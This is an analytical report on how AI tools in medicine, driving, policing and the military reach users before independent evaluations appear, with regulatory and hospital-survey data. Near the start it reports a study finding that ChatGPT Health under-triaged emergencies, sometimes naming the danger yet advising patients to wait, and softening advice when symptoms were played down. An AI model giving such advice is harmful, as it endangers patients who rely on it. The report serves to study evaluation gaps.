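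Digital Health Insights (2026) notes that in some cases the chatbot described the danger correctly but still advised the patient to wait. Playing down the symptoms in a case also made less urgent advice more likely, and epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for this effect. If 20 percent of cases would otherwise have received less urgent advice, that ratio would raise the share to about 75 percent.

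According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI had said in a news release that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That disclaimer doesn't address the finding, because someone with chest pain who asks whether to go to hospital tonight is not asking for a diagnosis but can still die from a wrong answer.

The test's 960 responses come from only 60 cases, so a few badly handled emergencies could account for much of the 52 percent. No patients took part, although the Oxford study suggests that the way people ask matters a great deal. Real users of ChatGPT Health might leave out details that the clinicians included, or they might go to hospital whatever it tells them.

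Even so, this is the best example so far of a short gap between deployment and evaluation. The researchers needed no hospital partner, and the journal published quickly. But the product had already reached millions of people, and seven weeks of use at that scale can involve more patients than a sepsis alert at one hospital does in years.

### How much proof does paperwork need?

In April 2026, Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg argued in Nature Medicine that too few studies test whether medical AI improves patients' health. According to a summary in *Viewpoint*, from Becker's Hospital Review, they say that most research measures accuracy on old or tightly controlled data, and that funders may reward novelty over rigorous tests of clinical effect. They want more randomised trials, measurement of outcomes that matter to patients, and monitoring after deployment. ICT&health's *AI in healthcare*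 (2026) applies the argument to AI scribes. Researchers study whether doctors like them, but doctors who no longer write their own notes might also think about their patients differently, and students might never learn to write notes.

The ISRCTN registry entry *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* describes a completed UCLA study meant to help fill the gap in evidence on AI scribes, but the study has no results so far. No published trial appears to have measured whether scribes change deaths, complications, missed diagnoses or wrong prescriptions, and the gap for those outcomes has lasted at least 42 months.

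Marcus notes in *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?* that the cardiologist Eric Topol found very little evidence that language models improve health outcomes, but made an exception for administrative help. A defender of AI scribes could also argue that a scribe recommends no treatment, that the doctor signs every note, and that doctors make mistakes when they type notes themselves. On this view, if the vendor promises only that doctors will spend less time typing, then typing time is the right thing to measure, and waiting years for a trial that measures deaths would leave exhausted doctors without help.

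This is a good argument about benefits, but it doesn't settle the question of harm. Suppose a woman with high blood pressure tells her cardiologist that she takes nebivolol, and the AI scribe mistranscribes the drug's name as a remark that she isn't having much fun. The cardiologist signs the note at the end of a long clinic without noticing the error. A month later she arrives at an emergency department with a racing heart. The doctor there checks the latest note for her medications, finds no mention of nebivolol, and gives her verapamil. Both drugs slow the heart, and together they can slow it dangerously.

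Other safeguards might stop this. The patient might mention the drug herself, or it might be on the separate medication list, in which case the ordering software could warn the doctor. But if the clinic updates that list from the note, one mistake defeats two safeguards. The risk from a note is roughly

harm per note = share with a dangerous error × share of those the signer misses × share of those someone acts on × share of those that injure the patient

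Researchers have rough estimates for the first two terms, from staged visits and planted errors. They have almost nothing on the last two.

The trials were too small to rule out a worrying rate of harm. UCLA's doctors used an AI scribe in about 15,000 visits. If one note in 10,000 led to a serious injury, we would expect 1.5 injuries in the trial, with a 22 percent chance of none. The trial would probably also have missed an injury that occurred months later at another hospital. *Beyond human ears* cites a health system whose doctors used scribes in more than 2.5 million visits over 14 months. At the same rate, about 250 of its patients would have been injured. Notes that doctors type themselves might lead to just as many injuries, or more, but nobody knows because the studies did not compare the two.

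The defenders are right that a scribe doesn't need a trial measuring deaths before hospitals can use it, but time savings alone are not enough evidence. A sensible minimum is to compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings and count the errors that could change treatment. If reviewers checked 500 notes and found no such errors, the true share of notes containing one would probably be below 0.6 percent. They could do this within weeks and repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model, which, as Afshar and Baumann point out, can happen without notice. The hospital would have to keep some recordings. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Nabla's scribe erased the audio, which would make this check impossible.

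## Medical devices, driverless cars, police and military software

Hospitals adopted most of the software described so far, and no rule required anyone to publish a test of it. A government might shorten the gap by requiring permission before a company sells a product, as it does for medical devices, or by requiring the company to report accidents afterwards, as it does for driverless taxis. Police report-writing software and the US military's chatbots face neither rule in the same form, so they offer a rough comparison.

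### Why authorised devices can lack published evidence

A company needs FDA authorisation to sell an AI medical device in the United States, unless the device is exempt decision-support software. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found that 96.2 percent of these authorisations up to June 2026 went through a route called 510(k). The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which doesn't always require a clinical study. The older device may have had little testing, and about a third of the AI devices cleared this way descend from devices that didn't use AI.

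Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) read the FDA's public documents on 903 devices for *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. They found a clinical performance study for 56 percent of the devices, a statement that no such study had been done for 24 percent, and no mention of one for the rest.

Companies give the FDA far more than these documents contain. FDA official Troy Tazbaz said in a news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2024) that regulators consider thousands of pages or more about each tool. Much of this material is confidential.

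Europe publishes even less. A device there needs a CE mark, and under the rules that applied until May 2021, companies could certify low-risk (class I) products themselves. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology: 100 commercially available products*, found that 32 of the 100 products they studied were in that class. Products in the next class needed an outside audit, but the results weren't in any public database. The current regulation requires clinical evidence for every product, but Antonissen and colleagues note that this evidence isn't public either.

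A company can bring a device to patients on unpublished evidence, because it has to convince only the regulator or auditor. Publishing a journal article after that can harm the company if the article reveals a weakness. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, add that insurers can cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they improve patients' outcomes.

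The regulator's check still has some value, because an official with the full file may learn more about a device than a journal's reviewers would. But a hospital can't read the file, so it often can't tell whether the company tested the device on patients like its own.

### How many authorised devices have a paper

| Products | With peer-reviewed evidence | Papers independent of the vendor |
|---|---|---|
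| European radiology AI, 2020 | 36 of 100 | 49% |
| European radiology AI, 2023 | 66% of 173 | 45% of those added since 2020 |
| Digital pathology AI | 11 of 26 (external validation only) | 17% |
| AI devices the FDA cleared up to July 2023 | 272 of 691 (39%) | Not reported |

The pathology figures come from *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology*, and the FDA figures come from Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. Vendors were involved in at least half of the papers wherever anyone checked, so the share of products with an independent evaluation is probably much lower than the figures in the middle column.

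The share of European radiology AI products with a published paper rose a lot in three years, partly because products that were new in 2020 had more time to attract a study. Figures from Antonissen and colleagues imply that about half of the 88 products newly listed since 2020 had a paper by March 2023, compared with 81 percent of the 85 older ones. Most of the papers measured accuracy, and only 31 percent of the products had a paper on anything else, such as doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs.

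In the United States, 44 percent of devices cleared before 2021 had a published paper, compared with 32 percent of those cleared later. The newer devices had been on the market for three years at most when Lin and colleagues finished collecting data in January 2024, so the lower figure doesn't show that companies have become more secretive.

Other studies give very different shares for FDA devices because they count different things. MedTech Dive reported on a study by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, in which 43 percent of 521 devices lacked published clinical validation. That would leave 57 percent with it, but the study relied on the FDA's public summaries, not on journals. Only 22 of the 521 had validation from a randomised trial (Medical Xpress, 2024). Abulibdeh and colleagues found peer-reviewed papers for 0.9 percent of devices, but they counted only papers linked to a registered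 trial. The 39 percent from Lin and colleagues is the closest to what a hospital would find by searching journals for a device.

None of these studies measured the time from authorisation to the first paper, and no study of AI devices appears to have done so. *Regulatory approval of new medical devices* (Marcus, Payne and colleagues, 2016) comes closest, but it covers devices of all kinds. It examined 218 new devices whose first clinical studies were published between 2000 and 2004. The FDA eventually authorised 99 of them. For 43 of those 99, authorisation came before the study was published, by a median of 12.5 months.

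The typical wait is probably longer, because the team started from papers rather than a list of devices. The data for a better estimate seem to exist. Van Leeuwen and colleagues plotted the year each product went on sale alongside the years of its papers, and *A trustworthy AI reality-check* lists market-entry dates and paper counts for 14 higher-risk products. Applying the Kaplan-Meier method to such a list would take an afternoon, although it would measure the wait from market entry rather than from first routine use.

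### Missing validation and recalls

Authorisation does not catch every faulty device, so missing studies matter more. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Of the 182 recalls in their data, 43 percent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Many recalls therefore happened before a typical independent study could have appeared.

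It's less clear that better testing would have prevented the recalls. Some AI devices are physical machines, and Lin and colleagues list recalls for low batteries, a cracked probe handle and lubricating grease that showed up on head scans. A larger test of the algorithm would not have found the grease. In Ren and colleagues' data, 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with hardware had a recall, compared with 2.1 percent of software sold alone. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but apparently not for whether a device included hardware.

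Ren and colleagues did adjust for it. In their raw data, 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical study had a recall, compared with 2.6 percent of devices with one. After adjustment, they estimated the one-year recall risk for a typical device at 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one. The uncertainty around both estimates was far larger than the difference between them. Validation may well prevent some recalls, but much of the raw association seems to come from other differences between the devices.

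Both teams also used FDA documents, not journals, to determine whether a device had been validated. Their results concern whether a company tested its device before selling it, so they can't show that a long wait for a published evaluation leads to recalls.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless taxis to the general public around Phoenix in October 2020, after giving some driverless rides to a smaller group. At about the same time, it released *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covered real and simulated collisions from 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators on board. According to the paper, minor crashes are common enough to compare after a few million miles, but serious crashes require many more miles.

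Since June 2021, the federal road safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. California also collects reports of miles driven. Outsiders can use these records together to calculate a crash rate without relying on a company to run the study.

Chen and Shladover compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (March 2024). Waymo, which had reported about a million driverless miles there, had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, while Cruise, which had reported about 750,000, had considerably more. The mileage was too small to compare serious crashes, but the result is useful because it distinguishes a better product from a worse one. Hospitals had no comparable public record of the mistakes made by competing sepsis alerts.

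The first journal comparisons also appeared in 2024, 39 to 50 months after the public launch. Waymo employees wrote one, and the insurer Swiss Re wrote the other with Waymo co-authors. The table also includes a later study from each group, as summarized in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

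| Year | Driverless miles | Written by | Result compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.8 million | Swiss Re and Waymo | Substantially fewer insurance claims |
| 2024 | 7.1 million | Waymo | 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury, 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes |
| 2024 | 25.3 million | Swiss Re and Waymo | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property claims |
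| 2025 | 56.7 million | Waymo | Largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections |

None of these four would end the gap under the main definition, because Waymo's employees helped write all of them. They also chose how to adjust the human crash rate for road type and for crashes that drivers never report, which affects the result. Still, the evidence is stronger than in most vendors' studies. Insurance claims and crash reports have different weaknesses, and both favour Waymo by a wide margin. In the 25.3-million-mile study, the reductions were still 90 and 86 percent when Waymo was compared only with people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Because companies must report their crashes, outsiders can check many of the numbers.

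*Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses the federal reports from every company. It compares the mix of crash types instead of crashes per mile. This requires no mileage data, but it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often.

Waymo's gap between deployment and published evaluation lasted many months, but its fleet drove little for most of that time. The first Waymo study covered 7.1 million miles, roughly what 500 American drivers travel in a year. The fleet's total mileage has since grown quickly, reaching 170.7 million by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026.

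Even that may not be enough to compare death rates. Human drivers in the United States average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles before we could be 95 percent confident that its rate was below that average, and no reporting rule could have produced this evidence by 2024.

### Police reports

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, introduced Draft One in April 2024. The software drafts police reports by running the audio, but not the video, from an officer's body camera through a variant of ChatGPT. The officer is supposed to correct the draft and replace bracketed placeholders with details, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that officers can also delete the placeholders. By August, the Associated Press (2024) had found police in Oklahoma City using Draft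 One.

A mistake in a police report can affect whether prosecutors charge someone, but Axon mainly advertised the time saved. At launch, Police Magazine quoted a sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, who said officers there spent 82 percent less time on reports. A year later, Axon (2025) put the figure for the same department at 67 percent.

The first independent study, *No Man's Hand*, released by October 2024, found that AI assistance made no significant difference to how long officers spent writing reports. The randomised trial covered 755 reports in a police department with 85 patrol officers. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, came to a similar conclusion after trying Draft One for three months, and decided not to keep it. According to the EFF, the deputy chief said that checking the drafts used up the time saved by not writing them.

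Axon's reported time savings look too high. The company reported, based on a user survey, that its software saved 2.2 million minutes on a little over 100,000 reports, or about 22 minutes each. In one department that Axon lists as a success, a report took only 24.6 minutes to write by hand, and the software cut that by 61 percent, or 15 minutes. Reports may take longer elsewhere, but officers may also overestimate how much time they save.

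There is less evidence on whether the reports are correct. In Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024), software-drafted reports scored better than officers' own on terminology and coherence, and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Two of 24 outside experts scored each of the 120 reports, without knowing which ones the software had drafted. But the experts apparently saw only the text, not the recordings.

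As with AI scribes, a better test would compare signed reports with the recordings. The EFF argued in July 2025 that neither police chiefs nor outside researchers could meaningfully audit how officers use Draft One, and that Axon had designed it that way. If so, researchers could still look for errors in a finished report but would struggle to tell whether the officer or the software had made them.

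### The military's chatbots

GenAI.mil, a website that gives US military staff access to commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million in its first six months (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*), and by September it had had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The site added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to the chatbots (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

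Much of the military's use of AI seems to be office work. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gives one example. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that streamlines work for units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. A wrong figure in a report to Congress is less dangerous than a missed case of sepsis, but one in a unit's fuel or ammunition plans could be serious.

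GenAI.mil appears to have no published evaluation as of December 2026, so its gap is at least 12 months. The Pentagon may have tested the chatbots privately. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports months of security testing before ChatGPT joined the platform for unclassified work. Such testing normally checks whether outsiders could get at the data, not whether the answers are right. Published tests of Gemini and ChatGPT give some indication of what the models can do, but they don't measure how often military staff catch the models' mistakes.

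### Do the rules shorten the gap?

| Software | Main rule | First routine use | Earliest known outside evaluation | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical devices | Permission before sale | Varies | Any paper, independent or not, for 39% of FDA-cleared devices | Not measured |
| Waymo's taxis | Crash reports, plus permits in California | October 2020 (public service) | March 2024, a preprint | 41 |
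| Draft One | Neither | April 2024 | October 2024, a preprint | 6 |
| GenAI.mil | Neither, apart from security approval | December 2025 | None known | Open, at least 12 |

The length of the gap alone doesn't show whether the rules help, because it also depends on what the first study measures. Draft One had the shortest gap and no special rule, but its first study measured writing time, which could be tested with one willing police department. Comparing injuries takes millions of miles of driving. If an evaluation of Draft One had to measure wrong details in signed reports, there might still be no published evaluation.

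Requiring companies to get permission to sell a product seems to do little to make them publish evidence. They must collect evidence to get permission, but they can keep most of it private, and more than half of FDA-cleared devices had no published paper. Stricter requirements may still reduce the number of untested products by keeping products off the market, though some of those might have been good. The number of new radiology products in Europe fell from 44 in 2020 to 4 in 2022, and Antonissen and colleagues think tougher regulation was probably one reason, along with a crowded market that put off investors.

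The case for compulsory reporting is stronger. The required reports let two outsiders compare competing companies, which would have been much harder with Draft One or a sepsis alert. They didn't produce an early evaluation of Waymo, but companies must keep filing them, so researchers can repeat the comparison when the software changes.

These cases can suggest causes but can't prove them, because they differ in more than their rules. Waymo's crashes make the news, whereas researchers would have to spread their attention over more than a thousand medical devices. A car crash is also easier to recognise than a missed tumour or a misleading sentence. The military has reasons for secrecy that a taxi company lacks. Governments also tend to regulate the products they consider most dangerous, and those may be the hardest to test, so a long gap could be a reason for a rule rather than a result of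 it.

A fairer comparison would use similar products under different rules. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that companies had certified some similar radiology products in different European classes, so one maker approved its own product while another needed an outside audit. Comparing how soon the first independent paper appeared on each kind would show more about the effect of requiring permission than comparing scanners with driverless taxis.

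## What predicts adoption ahead of the evidence

Differences in regulation only partly explain why some products spread before anyone has published a test of them. Differences among buyers also matter, and national surveys of US hospitals show which hospitals adopt AI first and which ones check it.

Fast adoption, adoption without testing and harm can each occur without the others, though people often treat them as one problem. UW Health gave its AI scribe to hundreds more clinicians, but only after a randomised trial. Harris Health in Houston was slow to adopt Epic's first sepsis model, but did so even after the Michigan study had shown that the model performed poorly. Seattle's children's hospital installed ordering software without the rise in deaths seen in Pittsburgh.

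Customer lists and surveys of use can show how fast hospitals adopt a product, and surveys can also record whether hospitals say they tested it. None of these sources contain data on patient outcomes, so they can't be used to measure harm. The surveys also don't record whether a published evaluation existed when a hospital started using a product, so they provide only indirect evidence about adoption before evaluation.

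### Which hospitals adopted AI first

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, by Yang and Graetz, covers 12 ambient AI products in Epic's app marketplace. It estimates that 2,784 of 6,561 US hospitals used Epic's records system in June 2025, and classes 1,744 of those (62.6 percent) as having adopted at least one of the products. DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor made up more than 80 percent of the installations.

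The table shows the estimated share of hospitals adopting a scribe, after adjustment for other differences between the hospitals.

| Characteristic | Group with higher adoption | Group with lower adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Nonprofit: 70.2% | For-profit: 28.8% |
| Workload per employee | Highest quarter: 73.1% | Lowest quarter: 61.7% |
| Operating margin | Highest quarter: 67.6% | Lowest quarter: 58.0% |
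| Location | Metropolitan: 64.7% | Elsewhere: 54.3% |
| Region | South: 69.5% | Midwest: 54.9% |

Government hospitals were between the other two ownership types, at 45.0 percent. Teaching status made no clear difference, although academic centres ran the main trials of scribes.

Because every hospital in an adopting system counted as an adopter, these figures describe health systems more than individual hospitals. This matters most for the ownership result. The study's percentages imply a sample of about 334 for-profit hospitals. If a few chains own most of them, a handful of decisions could account for their low adoption rate.

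In the national survey for 2025, Richwine and colleagues found almost no difference between for-profit and government hospitals in the use of generative AI (0.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 8 points either way). They counted generative AI of any kind and from any source, at hospitals with any record vendor. For-profit hospitals may therefore have been slow to adopt these 12 products at Epic sites, but not generative AI in general.

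The workload result also has more than one possible explanation. Yang and Graetz added a hospital's outpatient visits to its inpatient days and divided the total by its number of full-time employees. A high figure could mean that staff are overworked, or that the hospital has large clinics, where there are more conversations to write up. Overwork is the more likely explanation, because the number of outpatient visits did not predict adoption after adjustment.

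Across all record vendors, the best predictors of adoption were membership of a health system and use of Epic. In 2025, hospitals in a system were 24 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use predictive AI and 16 points more likely to use generative AI, after adjustment. The differences were 21 and 20 points for Epic's customers, and 13 and 11 points for hospitals with high operating margins. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar differences for predictive models in 2023 and 2024, of 27 points for system membership and 21 for use of a leading record vendor. In its raw data, 93 percent of teaching hospitals used such models, compared with 74 percent of others, but this difference disappeared after adjustment.

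Small, remote hospitals may be catching up in AI adoption. In 2025, critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are far from other hospitals, were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI. For generative AI, the difference was 3 points and could easily be due to chance.

Hospitals' own plans also predicted adoption well. Everson and colleagues found that in 2024, 24.7 percent of hospitals planned to add generative AI to their record system within a year. Together with the hospitals that already had it, they made up 56 percent of hospitals, close to the 61 percent that had it in 2025.

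### Do careful hospitals adopt later?

Everson and colleagues also tested whether a hospital's experience evaluating predictive models was related to its adoption of generative AI. They measured this experience by counting how many of three checks the hospital had done with its own data on most or all of its predictive models: testing for accuracy, testing for bias and monitoring after deployment.

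| Checks done on most or all predictive models | Used generative AI in 2024 | Planned to within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% |
| One | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 40% | 40% |

In the table, hospitals that did no checks were the least likely to use generative AI. They may lack the staff to install AI or test it. Among hospitals that did at least one check, those that did more were less likely to have started using it, but they were similarly interested. About 80 percent of the hospitals that did all three checks were using generative AI or planned to within a year, roughly the same share as hospitals that did one.

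Other differences between hospitals explain much of the delay, though some of these hospitals may have been cautious, as Everson and colleagues suggest. Of the hospitals that used or planned to use generative AI, the table implies that 78 percent of those with one check had already started, compared with 50 percent of those with all three. After adjustment, the 28-point gap shrank to 12 points (confidence interval 4.5 to 19.6).

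Ownership probably explains some of the difference in hospitals' adoption of generative AI. For-profit hospitals reported more checking than any other type, and only 6.5 percent of them used generative AI in 2024, though 51.4 percent planned to start within a year. If a few chains set the timetable for many of these hospitals, the low use could be mistaken for caution by each hospital separately.

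### Which hospitals use models they haven't checked

The first national figures on local testing come from a study by Paige Nong and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. The study used 2,425 hospitals' responses to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). About 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had checked the models for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had checked them for bias.

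The 61 percent probably refers to hospitals that had checked all or most of their models. Chang and colleagues give 63 percent for that group in the same survey, and their figure of 80 percent also includes hospitals that had checked only some or a few. If so, about a quarter of all US hospitals used predictive models in 2023 without reporting that they had checked most of them for accuracy. By 2024, the share had fallen to about a fifth.

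In 2024, only about 3 percent of hospitals using models said they had checked none of them for accuracy, but another 15 percent did not know. Not knowing is worrying in itself, because the form is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's technology. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 17 percent in 2024.

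Independent hospitals checked their predictive AI the least. In 2024, 31 percent of those using it had tested all or most of their models for bias, and 38 percent monitored them after deployment. The gap with other hospitals is growing. Between 2023 and 2024, the share testing for accuracy rose from 66 to 76 percent in larger systems but fell from 44 to 41 percent in independent hospitals.

But the hospitals that check least also use the least AI. The last column below combines the two figures from Chang and colleagues to estimate how many hospitals of each type use predictive AI without reporting that they have checked most of it.

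| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Users that checked accuracy of all or most models | All hospitals using mostly unchecked models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a larger system | 86% | 76% | 21% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 25% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 21% |
| Epic customers | 90% | 80% | 18% |
| Other vendors' customers | 50% | 52% | 24% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 12% |
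| Nonprofit | 80% | 72% | 22% |
| Government | 44% | 53% | 21% |

Independent hospitals and those in systems are about equally likely to be running mostly unchecked models. Large hospitals also treat far more patients, so most patients exposed to unchecked models are probably in the kinds of hospital that rank well for testing. Helping small hospitals is still worthwhile, but many patients elsewhere would still be exposed to unchecked models.

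The for-profit figure may be unreliable. In each year, these hospitals reported the same rate for accuracy as for bias (85 percent, then 83 percent), and the share using models they had developed themselves dropped from 83 to 43 percent in one year. So many hospitals are unlikely to have changed so quickly. More likely, a few chains answered for all their hospitals and one chain changed its answer.

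A bigger problem with using these figures to study adoption ahead of the evidence is that the survey recorded whether hospitals had evaluated their models, but not when. A hospital that ran a sepsis alert for two years before testing it would count as having evaluated it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* nevertheless describes hospitals as often failing to assess models before deploying them.

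Nong and colleagues suggest several reasons hospitals skip testing, including cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires it. Hospitals were less likely to test models for billing and outpatient follow-up than those for inpatient care, perhaps because they consider billing and follow-up models less dangerous.

Such models can still harm patients. The journalists' association describes a scheduling tool that the University of California, San Francisco examined. It predicted who would miss an appointment, partly from ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and double-booked those patients' slots. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician. Instead of double-booking, the hospital decided to offer likely no-shows flexible times, video visits and help with transport or childcare. A test of accuracy alone would not have revealed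 the problem, because the tool could have predicted missed appointments correctly and still harmed patients.

### Possible causes

The best-supported cause of fast adoption is that a product comes through the record system a hospital already has. Epic's customers were about 20 percentage points more likely to use AI in several analyses that adjusted for hospital size, ownership and system membership. In 2025, hospitals that used AI from their record vendor reported 2.5 more uses of AI than those that did not. But hospitals choose their record vendor, and Epic's customers may have more technical staff or more enthusiastic managers, which the surveys didn't measure. Also, 85 percent of hospitals with generative AI had at least some from a company other than their record vendor.

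Easy access to models doesn't seem to make hospitals less likely to check them. Epic's customers checked their models more often than other vendors' customers did. Nong and colleagues found more local testing at hospitals that had built their own models. Both findings can be true because many of Epic's customers also build models.

The evidence for subsidies is stronger. Hospitals eligible for HITECH payments adopted electronic records much faster than ineligible ones. But subsidies aren't necessary for fast adoption, since generative AI spread even faster without them.

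Staff demand probably helped scribes spread. The higher adoption at hospitals with heavier workloads fits this explanation, and so do executives' statements. In Fierce Healthcare, the head of the market research firm behind the 2026 survey of 120 health systems attributes adoption to staffing and financial pressures. Such statements are weak evidence, because the reasons executives give after a purchase may differ from those that led to it. Staff demand also doesn't explain the spread of sepsis alerts, which give nurses and doctors extra work.

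Hospitals may also copy each other. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, argued that processes that spread inefficient innovations can coexist with those that spread efficient ones. Abrahamson and Rosenkopf (1993), in *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons*, modelled how organisations can feel pressure to adopt an innovation because of how many others already have. An organisation may worry about looking different from its peers, or about falling behind them if the product turns out to be profitable. In the paper's simulations, any innovation with uncertain benefits could spread this way.

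Widespread use is poor evidence that a product works, because buyers may be copying each other. Suppose one of ten hospitals buys an AI scribe after studying it, a second buys once one hospital has it, a third once two have it, and so on. All ten end up with the scribe, although only one judged it on its merits. If the second hospital instead waits for two adopters, only the first ever buys, even though the product and the other nine hospitals are unchanged.

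Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, found that bandwagons could form in their model even when potential adopters heard about others' unprofitable experiences. This resembles the continued use of Epic's first sepsis model after the Michigan study, though the effort of replacing the model could also explain it.

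Everson and colleagues name imitation as a likely reason for the rapid spread of generative AI, but they did not test it. All 43 health systems in the Duke-led survey were pursuing ambient notes, while 53 percent reported a high degree of success with AI for clinical documentation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*. This may suggest that systems were copying each other, but they could also all have had the same problem with paperwork and been too early in their rollouts to report success.

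Hidden errors better explain why hospitals go without testing than why they buy a product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how a model performs across a hospital. A doctor who gets three false alarms in a shift doesn't know whether the model is poor or the shift was unusual, and she gets no alert for the patients it missed.

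Bias can be even harder to notice. The review describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past health spending to estimate how ill people were. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it selected too few Black patients. The audit used data on 49,618 patients, and no doctor could have seen the bias in her own clinic.

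### Why past rollouts can't rank the causes

The table scores six rollouts on four of these causes. It leaves out imitation because nobody appears to have measured it in any of the six rollouts. The scores are rough judgments, and some of the gaps are counted up to the release of a preprint.

| Rollout | Came with a product already in use | Subsidy or mandate | Users wanted it | Errors hard to see | Gap in months |
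|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic records | No | Yes | Doubtful | Some | Not measured |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Yes | Indirect (Medicare judges sepsis care) | Unknown | Yes | 30 to 41, from release |
| Ambient scribes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | At least 8 |
| Waymo's taxis | No | No | Yes | Less so | 41 |
| Axon's Draft One | Yes (body cameras) | No | Unknown | Yes | 6 |
| GenAI.mil | No | Unknown | Probably | Yes | Open, at least 12 |

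Counting the causes that apply to a product doesn't predict the length of its gap, which also depends on how hard the product is to test. Draft One came with cameras that police already used and makes errors that are hard to see, yet it had the shortest measured gap. Waymo's taxis had neither feature, but an outside evaluation took much longer to appear.

Even without that complication, six rollouts are too few to separate the effects of four causes. Four yes-or-no causes can combine in 16 ways, so six cases leave at least ten combinations unobserved. For example, only electronic records had a large subsidy. If they spread for some other reason unique to them, a reader of this table would wrongly credit the subsidy.

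A more serious problem is that the table includes only products that reached real users, so it can't show whether coming with a product customers already have makes adoption more likely. Suppose two-thirds of all software on offer comes this way, and that it makes no difference to adoption. We would still expect four of any six adopted products to have come this way. To find out whether it helps, we would also need to know how often it was true of products that nobody adopted.

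### Data that could separate the causes

Researchers would need a list of products, including ones that hospitals turned down, with the month each hospital began routine use, the date of its first local test, and the date of the first published evaluation. They could then study adoption speed and local testing separately, and see which hospitals started before either kind of evidence existed.

The national survey could supply part of this. The American Hospital Association's form (2026) asks about routine use of six kinds of tool, excluding pilots. These include sepsis detection and software that flags bleeding on head scans. The form doesn't ask which product the hospital uses or when routine use began. It asks what share of models the hospital has evaluated, but not whether it did this before deployment. Adding the product's name, the start date and the date of the first evaluation would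 make the survey much more useful.

In its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), the American Hospital Association asked hospitals what share of their generative AI tools they had evaluated on their own data. The answers could show whether hospitals test scribes and chatbots as often as risk scores. Richwine and colleagues used the survey but did not report those answers. The association sells the data, so another team could publish them.

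Researchers could also follow the same hospitals over time. Huang and colleagues had 4,055 yearly responses from 2,562 hospitals, so 1,493 hospitals must have answered in both 2023 and 2024. Researchers could check whether those that tested their predictive models in 2023 were slower to adopt generative AI afterwards. This would not prove that caution caused any delay, but it would show which came first.

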